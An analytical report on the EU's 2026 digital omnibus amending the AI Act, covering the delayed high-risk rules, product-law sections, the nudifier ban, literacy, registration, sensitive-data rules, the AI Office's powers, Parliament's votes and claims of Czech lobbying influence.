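| Registering systems that providers judge not high-risk | Required | Not required | Required, with a shorter form | Required, with a shorter form |
| Sensitive data for checking bias | Providers of high-risk systems, if strictly necessary | Any provider or deployer, if necessary | Any provider or deployer, if strictly necessary | Any provider or deployer, but "strictly" only for providers of high-risk systems |
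| Small mid-caps | No special relief | Some SME reliefs | Some SME reliefs | Some SME reliefs, "where appropriate" |
| AI Office | Supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model | More powers, and AI in very large online platforms | Similar, with detailed limits | Similar, except for critical infrastructure |

### An infusion pump under Section A

The infusion pump's dose check is a safety component, and the pump needs outside certification under medical-device law. Together, these make its AI high-risk, so the manufacturer has to comply with both medical-device law and the AI Act once the high-risk rules start.

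Medical-device law requires the manufacturer to manage the pump's risks, provide clinical evidence and show that the software works reliably. The AI Act's requirements are more specific to AI. The training data must represent the patients the pump will treat, so a pump for children needs data on children. The system must keep logs, and nurses must be able to understand its warnings and overrule it. It must also be accurate and hard to tamper with.

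The hospital also has duties as the deployer. It must follow the instructions, put trained people in charge of oversight, watch how the system performs and keep its logs.

One outside body checks the pump against both laws. Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, describes this as a combined conformity assessment. The manufacturer can also put the AI paperwork in its existing technical file and add AI risks to the risk and quality systems it already runs.

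Certification bodies were a weak point because they need expertise in AI as well as in medical devices. The Commission proposed letting a body apply once to work under both the AI Act and a product law. Bodies already approved under a product law would have had 18 months to apply under the AI Act. The Council wanted to let them assess high-risk AI during those 18 months, under certain conditions. The committees deleted the recitals on both points, presumably because their version left no product law in Section A.

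### The same pump under Section B

If medical-device law moved to Section B, the pump's AI would still be high-risk, but only a few of the AI Act's articles would apply to it directly. The most important ones require the Commission to take the Act's requirements into account when it makes detailed rules under the product laws. The committees would have added twelve more articles, numbered 110a to 110l, apparently one for each law they moved.

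| | Section A | Section B, before new product rules | Section B, after new product rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the dose-checking AI high-risk? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Where are the AI requirements? | In the AI Act | In the AI Act, which the committees wanted to treat as part of product law | In medical-device rules |
| Who certifies the pump? | A body competent under both laws | A body competent under medical-device law | A body competent under medical-device law |
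| Does the hospital have duties under the AI Act? | Yes | Hardly any | Hardly any |

A gap could open in the middle column. It would matter only from August 2028, because the high-risk rules would not apply to the pump before then. By then the Commission would have had more than two years to write the new product rules, but the recital on them only allows it to act and sets no deadline.

The committees tried to cover that period by treating the AI Act's main requirements as essential requirements under the product laws. In principle, the manufacturer would still have had to meet them, but it would have been less certain how to do so, because a harmonised standard written for the AI Act might not count under medical-device law.

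The hospital's duties are a bigger problem, because they are in a different part of the AI Act from the requirements the committees wanted to carry over, and medical-device law mainly covers manufacturers. A nurse would still have had a pump she could override, but the AI Act would no longer have required the hospital to train her to do it. Other health and employment law might have required that training, depending on the country.

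The negotiators evidently took the risk seriously. When they later drafted a similar arrangement for machinery alone, they gave the Commission a deadline of 2 August 2028 for the new rules, "to avoid a legal gap".

The committees' narrower definition of a safety component leaves some room for argument. Under their recital, an AI feature performs a safety function only if the product needs it to comply with EU safety requirements. Convenience and performance features do not count if their failure "would not directly create risks to health or safety". The pump's dose check clearly remains a safety component, while software that sorts its usage records for billing remains outside the definition. A feature that predicts when the battery needs replacing is harder to classify, because its purpose is maintenance but a flat battery could stop an infusion. Its manufacturer would probably argue that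 the risk is indirect.

### Is this double regulation?

Manufacturers object that they already prove their products safe under one law and should not have to do so again under another, a complaint their associations made in the letter of 12 March. The committees agreed, warning in their recital that overlapping requirements could raise costs and create legal uncertainty "without providing additional benefits" for health, safety or fundamental rights.

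The Council reached the opposite conclusion. In its view, the AI Act deals with problems specific to AI, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour, and adds to the product laws "without duplicating them". It wanted the Commission to explain to manufacturers how to combine the paperwork.

Manufacturers' complaint about duplication is fair for medical devices, because the AI Act and the medical device law both require risk management, documentation and monitoring after sale. It is weaker for products such as lifts, whose safety law contains nothing about training data. The committees' text treated these cases alike by moving all twelve laws together. Manufacturers can also already use a single file and a single assessment, which further weakens the complaint, although this helps only if the certification bodies are ready.

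According to Niestadt, the Standing Committee of European Doctors warned that revising laws such as the one on medical devices could stop the AI Act's safeguards for high-risk systems from applying. A pump could pass ordinary tests and still give poor warnings for a group of patients who were rare in its training data. Good clinical evidence might reveal this, but the AI Act requires the manufacturer to examine the training data itself.

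The consumer organisation BEUC's concerns about the omnibus included the changes to the rules on AI literacy, registration, sensitive data and small mid-caps. Taking twelve product laws out of the Act's direct reach would have been a larger change than any of those.

### What would count as a nudifier?

The committees' ban covers selling a nudifier, putting one into service or using one. Its wording is slightly imprecise, because it mentions an "identifiable natural person" for intimate parts but not for sexually explicit activities. The reference to consent implies a real person, though a quick reader could think the ban also covers sexual images of people who do not exist. The Council's draft avoids this ambiguity by mentioning an identifiable person in both halves of the definition.

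General image generators are a harder case than apps that advertise undressing people in photographs, because the same system can draw a birthday card or produce a fake nude. The committees therefore exempted companies with "effective safety measures" against fake nudes and continuing misuse.

Suppose a company's image generator refuses requests for nude pictures of real people, but a determined user gets one by rewording the request dozens of times. The committees' text does not make clear whether the filter was effective. Even a filter that stops 99.9% of attempts lets through 1,000 images per million attempts. A regulator would probably look at what the company did next. The company would have a good argument that it was still preventing misuse if it closed the loophole quickly, but not if it ignored complaints for months.

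The Council's text gave companies more guidance. Its ban covers systems designed to produce such images, and also systems where the images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the safeguards are ineffective. Under its recital, a company is not excused just because users need special prompts or repeated attempts. But the images have to be obtainable "without significant technical modifications", so the original provider of an open model would have a strong defence if someone downloaded it and retrained it to remove the safeguards. The recital also suggests measures, including cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse and filtering its output.

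The difference matters because prohibited practices carry the AI Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. A company facing a fine that large needs to know what "effective" means. But a detailed list of measures can go out of date quickly, and the committees' shorter wording would have let regulators raise their expectations as the technology improved.

The ban is meant to make the tools harder to find, but neither version would do much about private users. The AI Act does not impose deployers' duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so criminal law and other rules have to deal with the person who made the picture.

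The Council's ban was also wider. It included audio, and a separate Council ban covered systems that generate child sexual abuse material, even if the child is entirely synthetic. The committees' text would cover a fake image of a real child but not one of an invented child, because an invented child is not an identifiable person. The Council added an exception for law enforcement at the last minute. According to MLex, this was to let police generate such material to infiltrate paedophile networks.

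### Marking synthetic content

Providers of AI generators must mark their output in a machine-readable way so that software can detect it as artificial. This requirement was due to apply to all providers from 2 August 2026. The Commission and the Council wanted to give generators already on the market six more months, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association asked for six months beyond that, according to Niestadt. The committees allowed these generators only three more months.

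The grace period depends on when a generator was launched. Under the committees' version, a video generator that went on sale in July 2026 could have produced unmarked videos until November, while a rival launched in September would have had to mark its videos from the first day. This has some logic, since building marking into a new product is easier than adding it to an old one, but the older product may have far more users.

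The three-month difference is small compared with the delay to the high-risk rules. It would have inconvenienced any company that had planned around February and slightly reduced the number of unmarked fakes that winter.

### AI literacy and the Commission's savings

The EU's data protection authorities opposed the Commission's plan to end companies' AI literacy duty. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions. On 20 January 2026 they adopted a joint opinion on the omnibus (EDPB, *114th Plenary meeting*, 2026). They supported the omnibus's aim of making the AI Act easier to apply, but not at the expense of fundamental rights. According to Mondaq's summary (2026), they wanted to keep the literacy duty, the registration duty and the strict limits on sensitive data.

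On AI literacy, the committees partly followed them, keeping a duty on companies but weakening it. The Council kept the Commission's softer approach, in which authorities only encourage companies to act, and asked the AI Board, a body of member states' representatives, for recommendations.

The general literacy duty makes more difference for ordinary systems, such as a chatbot that an insurance company's staff use to draft letters, than for the CV-screening tool. Once the high-risk rules apply, an employer that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training, regardless of the literacy duty.

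The Commission attributed €222.75 million a year, over half of its claimed savings, to ending the duty. By restoring a duty, the committees put much of that saving in doubt.

How much of the saving would remain depends on what companies' literacy spending goes toward. If the insurer pays for a two-hour course, it would probably still pay for it under the committees' version. It would save only the cost of checking that each employee had learned enough and keeping the proof. If checking makes up most of the cost, the committees' version would keep much of the saving, but the Commission's estimate does not separate the cost of checking from the cost of training.

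### Registering the systems that escape the rules

Under the Commission's proposal, a provider that judged its Annex III system not to be high-risk would no longer have to register it. The provider would still have to document its reasons, and national authorities could ask to see them.

An authority can only ask for a document if it knows the system exists. If a company decided that its CV-screening tool merely sorted applications for a human to read, and told nobody, a regulator would probably find out only after a complaint. The European Economic and Social Committee, which generally supported the omnibus, also wanted providers to register such systems or notify the authorities where necessary.

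The telecommunications associations Connect Europe and GSMA supported the Commission's plan, but by mid-March neither the Council nor the committees did. Both kept registration and shortened the form. Their recitals used the same sentence, which called registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". Inside Privacy concluded before the trilogues that registration was very likely to survive.

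The shorter form seems a sensible compromise. It takes a provider little effort to fill in, and the public benefits mostly from knowing that the system exists and who is responsible for it.

### How strict is "strictly necessary"?

Under the original Act, only providers of high-risk systems could use sensitive personal data to find and correct bias, and only when this was strictly necessary. The Commission wanted to drop the word "strictly" and to let deployers, and providers of other AI systems and models, use such data for this purpose too.

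Suppose the maker of the CV-screening tool wants to use data on the ethnic origin of 10,000 past applicants. If the test is "necessary", the maker has to show that it needs such data to check for discrimination. It can expect harder questions under a "strictly necessary" test about whether data on 1,000 applicants would have been enough.

The dispute may matter less in practice than it seems, because every version lists the same safeguards. The company must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must limit re-use, control who has access and not pass the data to anyone else. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends. It must also record why it needed the data.

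The Council restored the word "strictly" for everyone, but the committees' main provision restored it only for providers of high-risk systems. Inside Privacy describes both texts as reinstating strict necessity, which is only partly accurate for the committees' text.

Rather oddly, the company that built the CV-screening tool would face a stricter test than an employer who used it, although the employer probably knows less about checking software for bias. The test would also be looser for systems that are not high-risk, even though there is usually less reason to use sensitive data for them. In its recital, the Council expects companies to need the data less often for such systems.

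The Council was therefore closer than the committees to the EDPB and EDPS on sensitive data, while the committees were closer on literacy. The doctors' organisation had also asked that sensitive data be used only when strictly necessary. The Computer & Communications Industry Association had welcomed the Commission's more permissive version, since a company that is not allowed to look at its users' ethnic origin can find it hard to prove that its system treats them equally.

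### Companies that have just outgrown SME status

A small mid-cap is a company too large to be an SME but with fewer than 750 employees and either no more than €150 million in turnover or no more than €129 million in total assets. The Commission wanted to give these companies simpler technical documentation and special consideration when authorities set fines, as SMEs already have. A software company that outgrew SME status by going from 240 employees to 260 could then still use the simpler documentation.

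The Council and the committees both accepted this, but the committees added in their recital that the reliefs should apply "where appropriate" and without weakening the level of protection. The addition is more a reassurance for critics such as BEUC than a new restriction, because it removes no particular relief.

BEUC's concern has some merit, because a system is no less risky when its provider has only 600 employees. Such a company could sell a CV-screening tool to thousands of employers. But the tool would still have to meet the high-risk requirements under the relief, and the estimated saving of €2.5 million a year suggests the change is modest.

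All three versions would also let every SME use a simplified quality management system. The original Act limited this to microenterprises, which have fewer than ten employees.

### More power for the AI Office

The Commission wanted to strengthen its AI Office's control over systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. For example, OpenAI builds ChatGPT on its own models, so the AI Office would supervise ChatGPT. If a Czech company built a CV-screening tool on one of those models, the Czech authorities would normally supervise the tool.

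Large technology companies often train a model in one subsidiary and sell the product through another. According to Inside Privacy, the Council and the committees both treated companies in the same group together so that the AI Office would cover these cases too.

The committees left supervision of AI for critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water supply, to national authorities instead of the AI Office. All versions already did this for AI in products under Annex I. The Council made different exceptions, mainly where a specialised national authority already supervises the sector.

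The Council also wanted the law itself to set the rules for how the AI Office could demand information, inspect premises, accept binding commitments from companies and impose fines. The committees kept the Commission's plan to leave those rules to a later implementing act, a detailed measure that the Commission adopts under an existing law. The Council's approach gave companies more protection against regulatory overreach and gave the AI Office a firmer legal basis if a company challenged a fine in court.

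The committees were more concerned about whether the AI Office could do the work. They called for adequate money, equipment and staff, including enough people with an in-depth understanding of AI. But their recital leaves the EU's normal budget procedure unchanged, so it would not by itself have provided any money. They were also wary of having the Commission certify systems itself. If a system supervised by the AI Office needed outside certification, the Commission would have to ensure that somebody carried it out.

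The AI Office would also be able to run an EU-level sandbox. The committees gave SMEs and small mid-caps priority access to it and wanted data protection authorities involved wherever a sandbox used personal data. The EDPB and EDPS had asked for such a role, according to Niestadt.

Finally, the committees set a deadline for the Commission's guidance on monitoring high-risk systems after sale. The original Act provided for a binding template for providers' monitoring plans. The Commission wanted to replace it with guidance and proposed no date. The committees accepted guidance but asked for it to include a template by 2 February 2027, ten months before the CV-screening company would need the template.

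## How did the members vote, and how much of their text became law?

The committees' dates for the high-risk rules became law unchanged. Their biggest change would have moved twelve product laws out of the AI Act's direct reach, but the final law moved only one, on machinery.

Members voted on the omnibus four times, twice before the talks with the Council and twice after them:

| Date | Who voted | On what | For | Against | Abstained |
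|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 March | IMCO and LIBE | The committees' report | 101 | 9 | 8 |
| 26 March | Full Parliament | The negotiating mandate | 569 | 45 | 23 |
| 2 June | IMCO and LIBE | The deal with the Council | 93 | 4 | 15 |
| 16 June | Full Parliament | The same deal | 423 | 57 | 174 |

### The March votes

The text received 101 votes in favour on 18 March. At least 29 came from the 45 participating members outside the EPP, the S&D and Renew, because only 73 members of those three groups took part and one of them, from the EPP, voted against.

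Some of them came from the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR), to the right of the EPP. Piotr Müller, the ECR's IMCO negotiator, called the vote "a step forward, but only a partial one" in the group's statement from the same day, *ECR backs AI Omnibus but warns*. He wanted Parliament to remove obligations that companies cannot meet in practice and leave more room for research and business use. He also regretted that the committees had rejected an ECR amendment requiring the Commission to keep records of its exchanges with major AI providers. The request was reasonable because the omnibus would give the Commission more power over some of the same companies.

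Most of the other eight votes against likely came from The Left, since it was the only group to vote mainly against the final law in June.

The full Parliament adopted the committees' amendments eight days later by an even larger margin. It then sent the file back to the committees for talks with the Council, according to its official summary of the vote, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. Only 68 members voted against or abstained. The three groups to the right of the EPP have almost 200 members, so many of them almost certainly voted for the amendments.

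### The trilogue

Parliament and the Council had already agreed on the dates, so the trilogue was mainly about product rules. On 28 April the negotiators talked for twelve hours without reaching a deal. People with direct knowledge of the talks told Foo, reporting for Reuters, that some countries and some members of Parliament had insisted on exempting industries already covered by sectoral rules.

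The dispute was within the Council as well as between the Council and Parliament. Most governments disliked the exemption, but Germany pushed hard for it, Bracy reports in *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*.

Kim van Sparrentak, the Greens' negotiator in IMCO, said after the failed session that Big Tech was "probably popping champagne". Without a deal, however, the large technology companies would also have had to meet the August deadline, which makes her conclusion odd. Her claim that companies which had done their homework now faced chaos was more convincing, because with three months to go, the provider of a CV-screening tool did not know whether the deadline would apply to it.

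The negotiators met again the following week and reached a deal in the early hours of 7 May. Parliament had wanted to move all twelve laws to Section B, but the negotiators moved only the machinery law and left the other eleven in Section A, as the Council had wanted. In return, the Commission got a new power to limit individual AI Act requirements for products whose own safety law already gives equivalent protection.

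The negotiators seem to have added this power themselves. The recital that explains it appears only in the final agreement column of the trilogue table, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, and not in either side's mandate.

### Who abstained in June?

Support first showed signs of weakening on 2 June, when IMCO and LIBE voted on the deal and abstentions rose to 15, from 8 in March (Agence Europe, *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light*, 2026). Two weeks later, 174 members abstained in the full Parliament.

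HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, a page on an independent website that compiles Parliament's roll calls, gives the result by group:

| Group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPP | 167 | 0 | 1 |
| S&D | 114 | 4 | 11 |
| Renew | 57 | 0 | 11 |
| Greens/EFA | 35 | 2 | 9 |
| The Left | 8 | 31 | 2 |
| ECR | 13 | 0 | 62 |
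| Patriots for Europe | 20 | 6 | 51 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations (ESN) | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| Non-attached members | 9 | 14 | 5 |

The ECR, the Patriots and the ESN account for 135 of the 174 abstentions. All three groups thought the law simplified too little. Pisonero Hernández reports in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* that Müller announced the ECR's abstention during the debate on 15 June, saying the law did not go far enough in simplifying the rules or supporting the development of AI.

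Müller had made much the same complaint in March and still voted for the text. The product laws most likely explain the change. The March text would have moved twelve of them out of the Act's direct reach, while the June text moved only one, which gave the right much less reason to support it.

By abstaining, the ECR could also show its dissatisfaction without endangering the delay, which it supported. The EPP, the S&D and Renew cast 338 votes for the law, more than half of the 654 total, so it would have passed even if everyone else had voted against it.

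Parliament voted 468 to 135, with 51 abstentions, against the Patriots' motion to reject the deal. It never voted on the ECR's amendments because a majority supported the compromise text first.

Renew also thought the simplification too modest, but most of its members voted for the law. The Greens and The Left, by contrast, saw no need to reopen the AI Act and said the EU had "yielded to blackmail", though they welcomed the ban on nudifiers. In the vote, 35 of the 46 Greens who took part supported the law, while 31 of the 41 members of The Left opposed it. For a Green member, the June text was clearly better than the March one because eleven product laws had gone back under the Act.

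The vote also split along national lines, with only 7 of the 73 French members who took part voting for the law and 57 abstaining. Szczepanski reported two days after the vote that the French members of Renew and the Socialists largely abstained, which may explain most of the 22 abstentions in those two groups. She adds that the French Socialists voted against the deal, but the whole S&D group cast only four votes against it in the final roll call.

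Czech members were among the law's strongest supporters. Of the 21, 17 voted for it, none voted against, two abstained and two did not vote. ANO, the party of the Czech prime minister, Andrej Babiš, has seven members and sits with the Patriots, most of whom abstained. At least three ANO members must have voted for the law, because only four Czech members abstained or did not vote.

### From the deal to the Official Journal

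The member states' ambassadors approved the deal on 13 May, according to Agence Europe's *EU ambassadors approve provisional agreement on AI Omnibus package* (2026). That day, the Council promised Parliament in a letter to accept the text if Parliament adopted it unchanged. Accordingly, Parliament replaced all its March amendments with the negotiated text in its resolution of 16 June.

The Council adopted the law on 29 June, and the presidents of the two institutions signed it on 8 July. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline.

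The law delays the AI Act's high-risk requirements, but most of the rest of the Act started to apply on 2 August as planned. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warned companies not to mistake the law for a broad pause. Kokalari told the June plenary that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act", according to Parliament's press release on the vote. McNamara more accurately described the law as extending "certain timelines while preserving the AI Act's architecture".

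### The committees' text and the law

| Subject | Committees, 18 March | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk rules for Annex III systems | From 2 December 2027 | Same |
| High-risk rules for Annex I systems | From 2 August 2028 | Same |
| Product laws in Section A | Move all twelve to Section B | Move machinery only |
| Safety component | Narrower definition | Narrower definition, but with a stronger safeguard |
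| Nudifiers | Ban on images and videos | Ban that includes audio, plus a ban on systems that make child sexual abuse material |
| Marking the output of generators already on sale | From 2 November 2026 | From 2 December 2026 |
| AI literacy | Companies must support it | Same |
| Registering systems that providers judge not high-risk | Keep, with a shorter form | Same |
| Sensitive data for checking bias | "Strictly necessary" only for providers of high-risk systems | "Strictly necessary" for everyone |
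| Guidance on monitoring systems after sale | By 2 February 2027 | By 2 September 2027 |

The law follows the Council on most of the points where the committees lost. The committees did best on literacy, registration and marking, where they had defended the original Act against the Commission.

### Machinery

A factory saw might have a camera and an AI system that stops the blade when it recognises a hand. If that makes the saw's AI high-risk, its manufacturer will follow the AI requirements in the EU's Machinery Regulation instead of those in the AI Act. The Commission has to write those requirements, which must reflect the Act's main requirements, including those on training data, human oversight and accuracy. They must also reflect its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

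The final law solves one problem with the committees' plan by letting manufacturers rely on the AI Act's harmonised standards until machinery standards for AI exist, so the standards bodies' work will not be wasted.

The law leaves two other gaps. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. Under the committees' text, the AI Act's own requirements would have counted as part of product law until the new ones applied, but the law drops this fallback. If the Commission misses the deadline, as it has missed others under the Act, there could be a gap. The list of rules to carry over also omits all the duties of deployers, so the AI Act will not require the factory to assign trained people to oversee the saw's AI, although workplace safety law may well require something similar.

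### The infusion pump stays under the Act

Medical devices remain in Section A, so the AI Act will apply directly to the infusion pump from August 2028. The Commission could still use its new power to give the manufacturer some relief. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify which requirements it will limit, for which systems and under what conditions. It could decide, for example, that the risk management required by medical-device law is as good as the AI Act's, and let the manufacturer follow only the medical-device rules on risk management.

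A limit is legal only if the product law protects people at least as well on that point and the overall level of protection does not fall. It can apply to most of the manufacturer's obligations but not to the hospital's duties as a deployer, so the hospital must still assign trained people to oversee the pump.

Bracy's report on the deal describes these measures as implementing acts, but the final law makes them delegated acts. The difference matters because Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act within three months.

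Neither side was satisfied. Agustín Reyna, director general of the consumer organisation BEUC, told Bracy that future delegated acts "could undermine current safeguards". DIGITALEUROPE welcomed the change for machinery but called the deal a "missed opportunity" for makers of medical devices, 95% of which it says are startups or small and medium-sized companies. These companies will have to comply with both laws unless the Commission finds equivalent requirements. Whether BEUC is right depends on how broadly the Commission interprets "equivalent", which nobody will know until it publishes its decisions.

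The law gives manufacturers some quicker help with certification. Bodies already approved under a product law can assess high-risk AI without separate approval under the AI Act if their existing approval covered certain requirements on independence and competence. These bodies must still apply for approval under the Act by 28 January 2028.

### What is a safety component now?

Under the final definition, a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. The pump's dose check has such a function. Features used only for purposes such as convenience, efficiency or quality control do not count, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

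That exception makes the law a little stricter than the committees' text. Their recital excluded features whose failure would not "directly" create a risk, and the law omits that word. If wrongly predicting when the pump's battery needs replacing could stop an infusion, the manufacturer will find it harder to argue that the definition excludes the feature.

The law also adds that a product does not become high-risk solely because it needs outside certification for other risks, such as radio interference.

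### A wider ban on nudifiers

The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers realistic images, videos and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. The law also includes the Council's separate ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material, with an exception where national law allows the activity, for example for police investigations or to test whether a system complies.

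For providers of general image generators, the law mostly follows the Council's version. They break the ban if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and their safeguards are inadequate. Under the recital, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely. A single filter failure therefore does not automatically put a company in breach, but the company must correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

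Companies that use AI are in breach only if they use it for the purpose of making the banned material, so accidental results do not count. Improving the contrast of an existing intimate picture does not count either, as long as the edit does not expose more of the person or change the sexual activity shown.

A Czech news agency report in e15, *Brusel přitvrdil vůči umělé inteligenci. Definitivně zakázal populární svlékací aplikace*, credits a Czech politician, apparently the Greens' negotiator Markéta Gregorová, with getting the ban on undressing apps into the proposal. She may have worked for it in Parliament, but the Council had put a ban in its own mandate before the committees voted.

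### Marking, literacy and registration

The compromise date for marking AI output is 2 December 2026, one month later than Parliament wanted and two months earlier than the Council wanted. The provider of a video generator that went on sale before August therefore had four months to start marking its videos. BEUC disliked most of the deal but supported the shorter deadline and the return of registration.

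Parliament got almost everything it wanted on AI literacy. Companies keep the softened duty, and the Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply. The law also adds the Council's idea that the AI Board should make recommendations, though these are for the Commission and the member states.

Registration survived with the shorter form that both institutions had wanted.

### Sensitive data

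The Council won on sensitive data. The final law applies the "strictly necessary" test to the providers and deployers of all AI systems.

This removes the odd difference between the provider of a CV-screening tool and an employer that uses it, and is closer to what the EU's data protection authorities had requested. The omnibus still benefits companies by extending the permission to check for bias with such data beyond providers of high-risk systems. The law makes clear that this wider permission does not oblige anyone else to carry out such checks.

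### The AI Office and smaller changes

The law leaves supervision of AI for critical infrastructure to national authorities, as the committees wanted. It does the same for AI in the administration of justice and for certain systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions. It also sets out the AI Office's powers in detail, as the Council had proposed. The Office can inspect a company's premises, make the company's commitments legally binding and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover.

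The law also addresses the committees' concern about staffing by requiring "adequate resources" for the AI Office, but again it does not guarantee any money.

Small mid-caps get a lower limit on fines, except for prohibited practices such as selling a nudifier. For breaking the high-risk rules, the limit was previously €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever was higher. It is now whichever is lower, so the maximum fine for a small mid-cap with €100 million in turnover falls from €15 million to €3 million.

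Companies will have to wait longer for regulatory sandboxes, part of the promised support, because the law gives member states until 2 August 2027 to set them up. The provider of a CV-screening tool may therefore have only four months to use one before it has to comply.

Industry lobbies were unimpressed by the result. Boniface de Champris of the Computer & Communications Industry Association told Bracy there was a "glaring gap" between politicians' talk of simplification and what they had delivered. His association called the postponement the "bare minimum". Kai Zenner, who works for Axel Voss, the EPP's negotiator in LIBE, thought the changes were positive but minor, and said the EU's digital laws still needed a major overhaul.

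## Did Czech lobbying bring about the delay?

Czech lobbying probably did not bring about the delay, though it may have contributed. The Czech government asked for a delay early and openly, but the Commission was already considering one by then, and more powerful governments and lobbies wanted much the same thing.

Jan Kavalírek made a bigger claim in June 2026, in an article by Sedlák for the Czech news site Lupa.cz. "Thanks to our initiative, the whole of Europe gained extra time," he said. Sedlák also called the delay largely the work of the Czech Republic. He quotes only Kavalírek, who also took the article's photograph of the Czech negotiating team.

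"Our initiative" could mean at least three things:

- the Czech government put the idea of a delay on the EU's agenda in June 2025;
- it then won over other governments in the Council;
- lobbying for Czech industry in 2026 shaped Parliament's text.

Kavalírek could be right about the agenda and wrong about Parliament, so each claim needs its own evidence.

### Who credits the Czechs?

Nearly everyone who credits the Czechs with the delay is Czech. In November 2025 the Confederation of Industry (Svaz průmyslu) announced that it and the country had played a "key role" in the Commission's proposal (*Digitální omnibus*, 2025). According to another Lupa.cz article, which CTU reprinted, the Czechs negotiated the delay "after a night shift in Brussels".

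That night shift was presumably the trilogue that ended on 7 May 2026. Cyprus, which held the Council presidency, negotiated for all 27 governments. Czech officials could have helped prepare its position, and two Czech members of Parliament were shadow rapporteurs, but the Czech government did not negotiate the deal.

Bertuzzi, Andrews and heise confirm the request, but they wrote in June 2025, too early to report its effect. *The Omnibus AI package weakens EU artificial intelligence regulation*, a June 2026 analysis from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), names Poland and Denmark among the governments that favoured deregulation but does not mention the Czech Republic. The institute may pay more attention to Poland because it is Polish, just as Czech journalists pay more attention to the Czech role.

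The official papers don't attribute the delay to Czech lobbying either. The Commission's explanatory memorandum for the *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* describes discussions with member states in June and September 2025 but does not single out any government. In the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (part on AI)* (2025), a discussion paper from December, the Danish presidency attributes the push for a quick extension to "wishes from the Commission, Member States and European companies". The co-rapporteurs, in their statement in the European Parliament report, justify the delay by citing late standards, guidelines and national preparations.

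These papers do not credit Czechia, but they do not credit Germany or Poland either. Such papers rarely credit individual governments, so the omission is weak evidence against the Czech claim.

Claims about one's own influence are also weak evidence. Kavalírek has worked as a lobbyist since January 2026, a job in which a reputation for influencing EU law is valuable. DIGITALEUROPE, the technology federation, likewise writes that it has been "leading industry calls for AI Act simplification" since early 2025. Both may be sincere, but lobbyists rarely know about everyone else's meetings, so they can easily overestimate their part in a result that many others were working for.

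### How do researchers measure influence?

In *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (2008), the political scientist Andreas Dür compared the main methods of measuring an interest group's influence. Researchers can compare what a group wanted with what it got (preference attainment), follow a decision step by step to see who changed whose mind (process tracing), or ask participants and observers who had influence (attributed influence).

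Each method has a weakness. A group can get what it wanted by luck, the decisive conversation may have left no record, and opinions about who was influential may only reflect reputations. Dür therefore recommends combining the methods.

Lobbyists also rarely work alone. Heike Klüver, in *Lobbying in the European Union* (2013), used text analysis to compare the positions of almost 2,700 interest groups with EU policy on 56 issues. She found that a group's success depended heavily on how much information its whole side supplied and how much economic power and public support that side had. If she is right, it makes more sense to ask how strong the supporters of a delay were together than to ask which of them won it.

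Both studies concern interest groups, and Kavalírek made the 2025 request as a deputy minister. But the same problem applies to governments. If six people push a stuck car and it moves, each can truthfully say they pushed, but you can't tell whether one of them made the difference unless you know whether the other five could have moved it.

### Did the Czechs get what they asked for?

They got part of it: 16 months for Annex III systems and 12 months for Annex I systems, instead of 24 for both.

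A simple way to score this is to work out how much of the gap between the old date and the requested date the law closed. For Annex III systems, the gap was 24 months and the new date is eight months short of the request, so the law closed 16/24 of the gap, or 67%. Here is the same calculation for others who asked for specific delays:

| Who asked | Delay requested | Score for Annex III | Score for Annex I |
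|---|---|---|---|
| Czech government, June 2025 | 24 months | 67% | 50% |
| Chief executives of European companies, July 2025 | 24 months | 67% | 50% |
| German government, February 2026 | 12 months | 67% | 100% |
| Computer & Communications Industry Association, early 2026 | 16 and 12 months | 100% | 100% |

Germany made its request in written comments on the draft Council text that the Council's secretariat circulated on 5 March 2026. Germany loses points on Annex III because the law gave four months more than Germany wanted.

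A good score in the table does not prove influence. The Computer & Communications Industry Association gets full marks, but it asked for dates that the Commission had already proposed. The Czech government and the chief executives get identical scores, so the scores don't show which of them mattered more, if either did.

If the request also covered general-purpose models and national authorities, as Andrews's report implies, the Czech score on those is zero.

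It isn't clear what kind of delay the Czechs wanted. Kavalírek asked for a flat two years. Five months later, the confederation Svaz průmyslu wrote that the Commission had met a fundamental Czech demand by making the high-risk rules wait for the standards. Parliament and the Council then removed that condition and fixed the dates, which brought the law closer in form to Kavalírek's request and further from what the confederation had welcomed. Almost any delay would have counted as a Czech victory if both a conditional and an unconditional one do.

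### Did Prague put the idea on the agenda?

The idea of a delay was already public before Kavalírek spoke to the ministers in Luxembourg on 6 June 2025. DLA Piper's *The European Commission considers pause on AI Act's entry into application* (2025), dated 4 June, says that reports in May had suggested the Commission might postpone parts of the Act. It describes the coming discussion as the result of "a Polish-led initiative".

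On the day of the ministers' meeting, the Commission opened a consultation on the high-risk rules, and it was considering changes to some of them, according to Pinsent Masons' *Ideas to simplify EU digital rulebook put to law makers*. The Commission must have prepared that consultation before it heard the Czech request.

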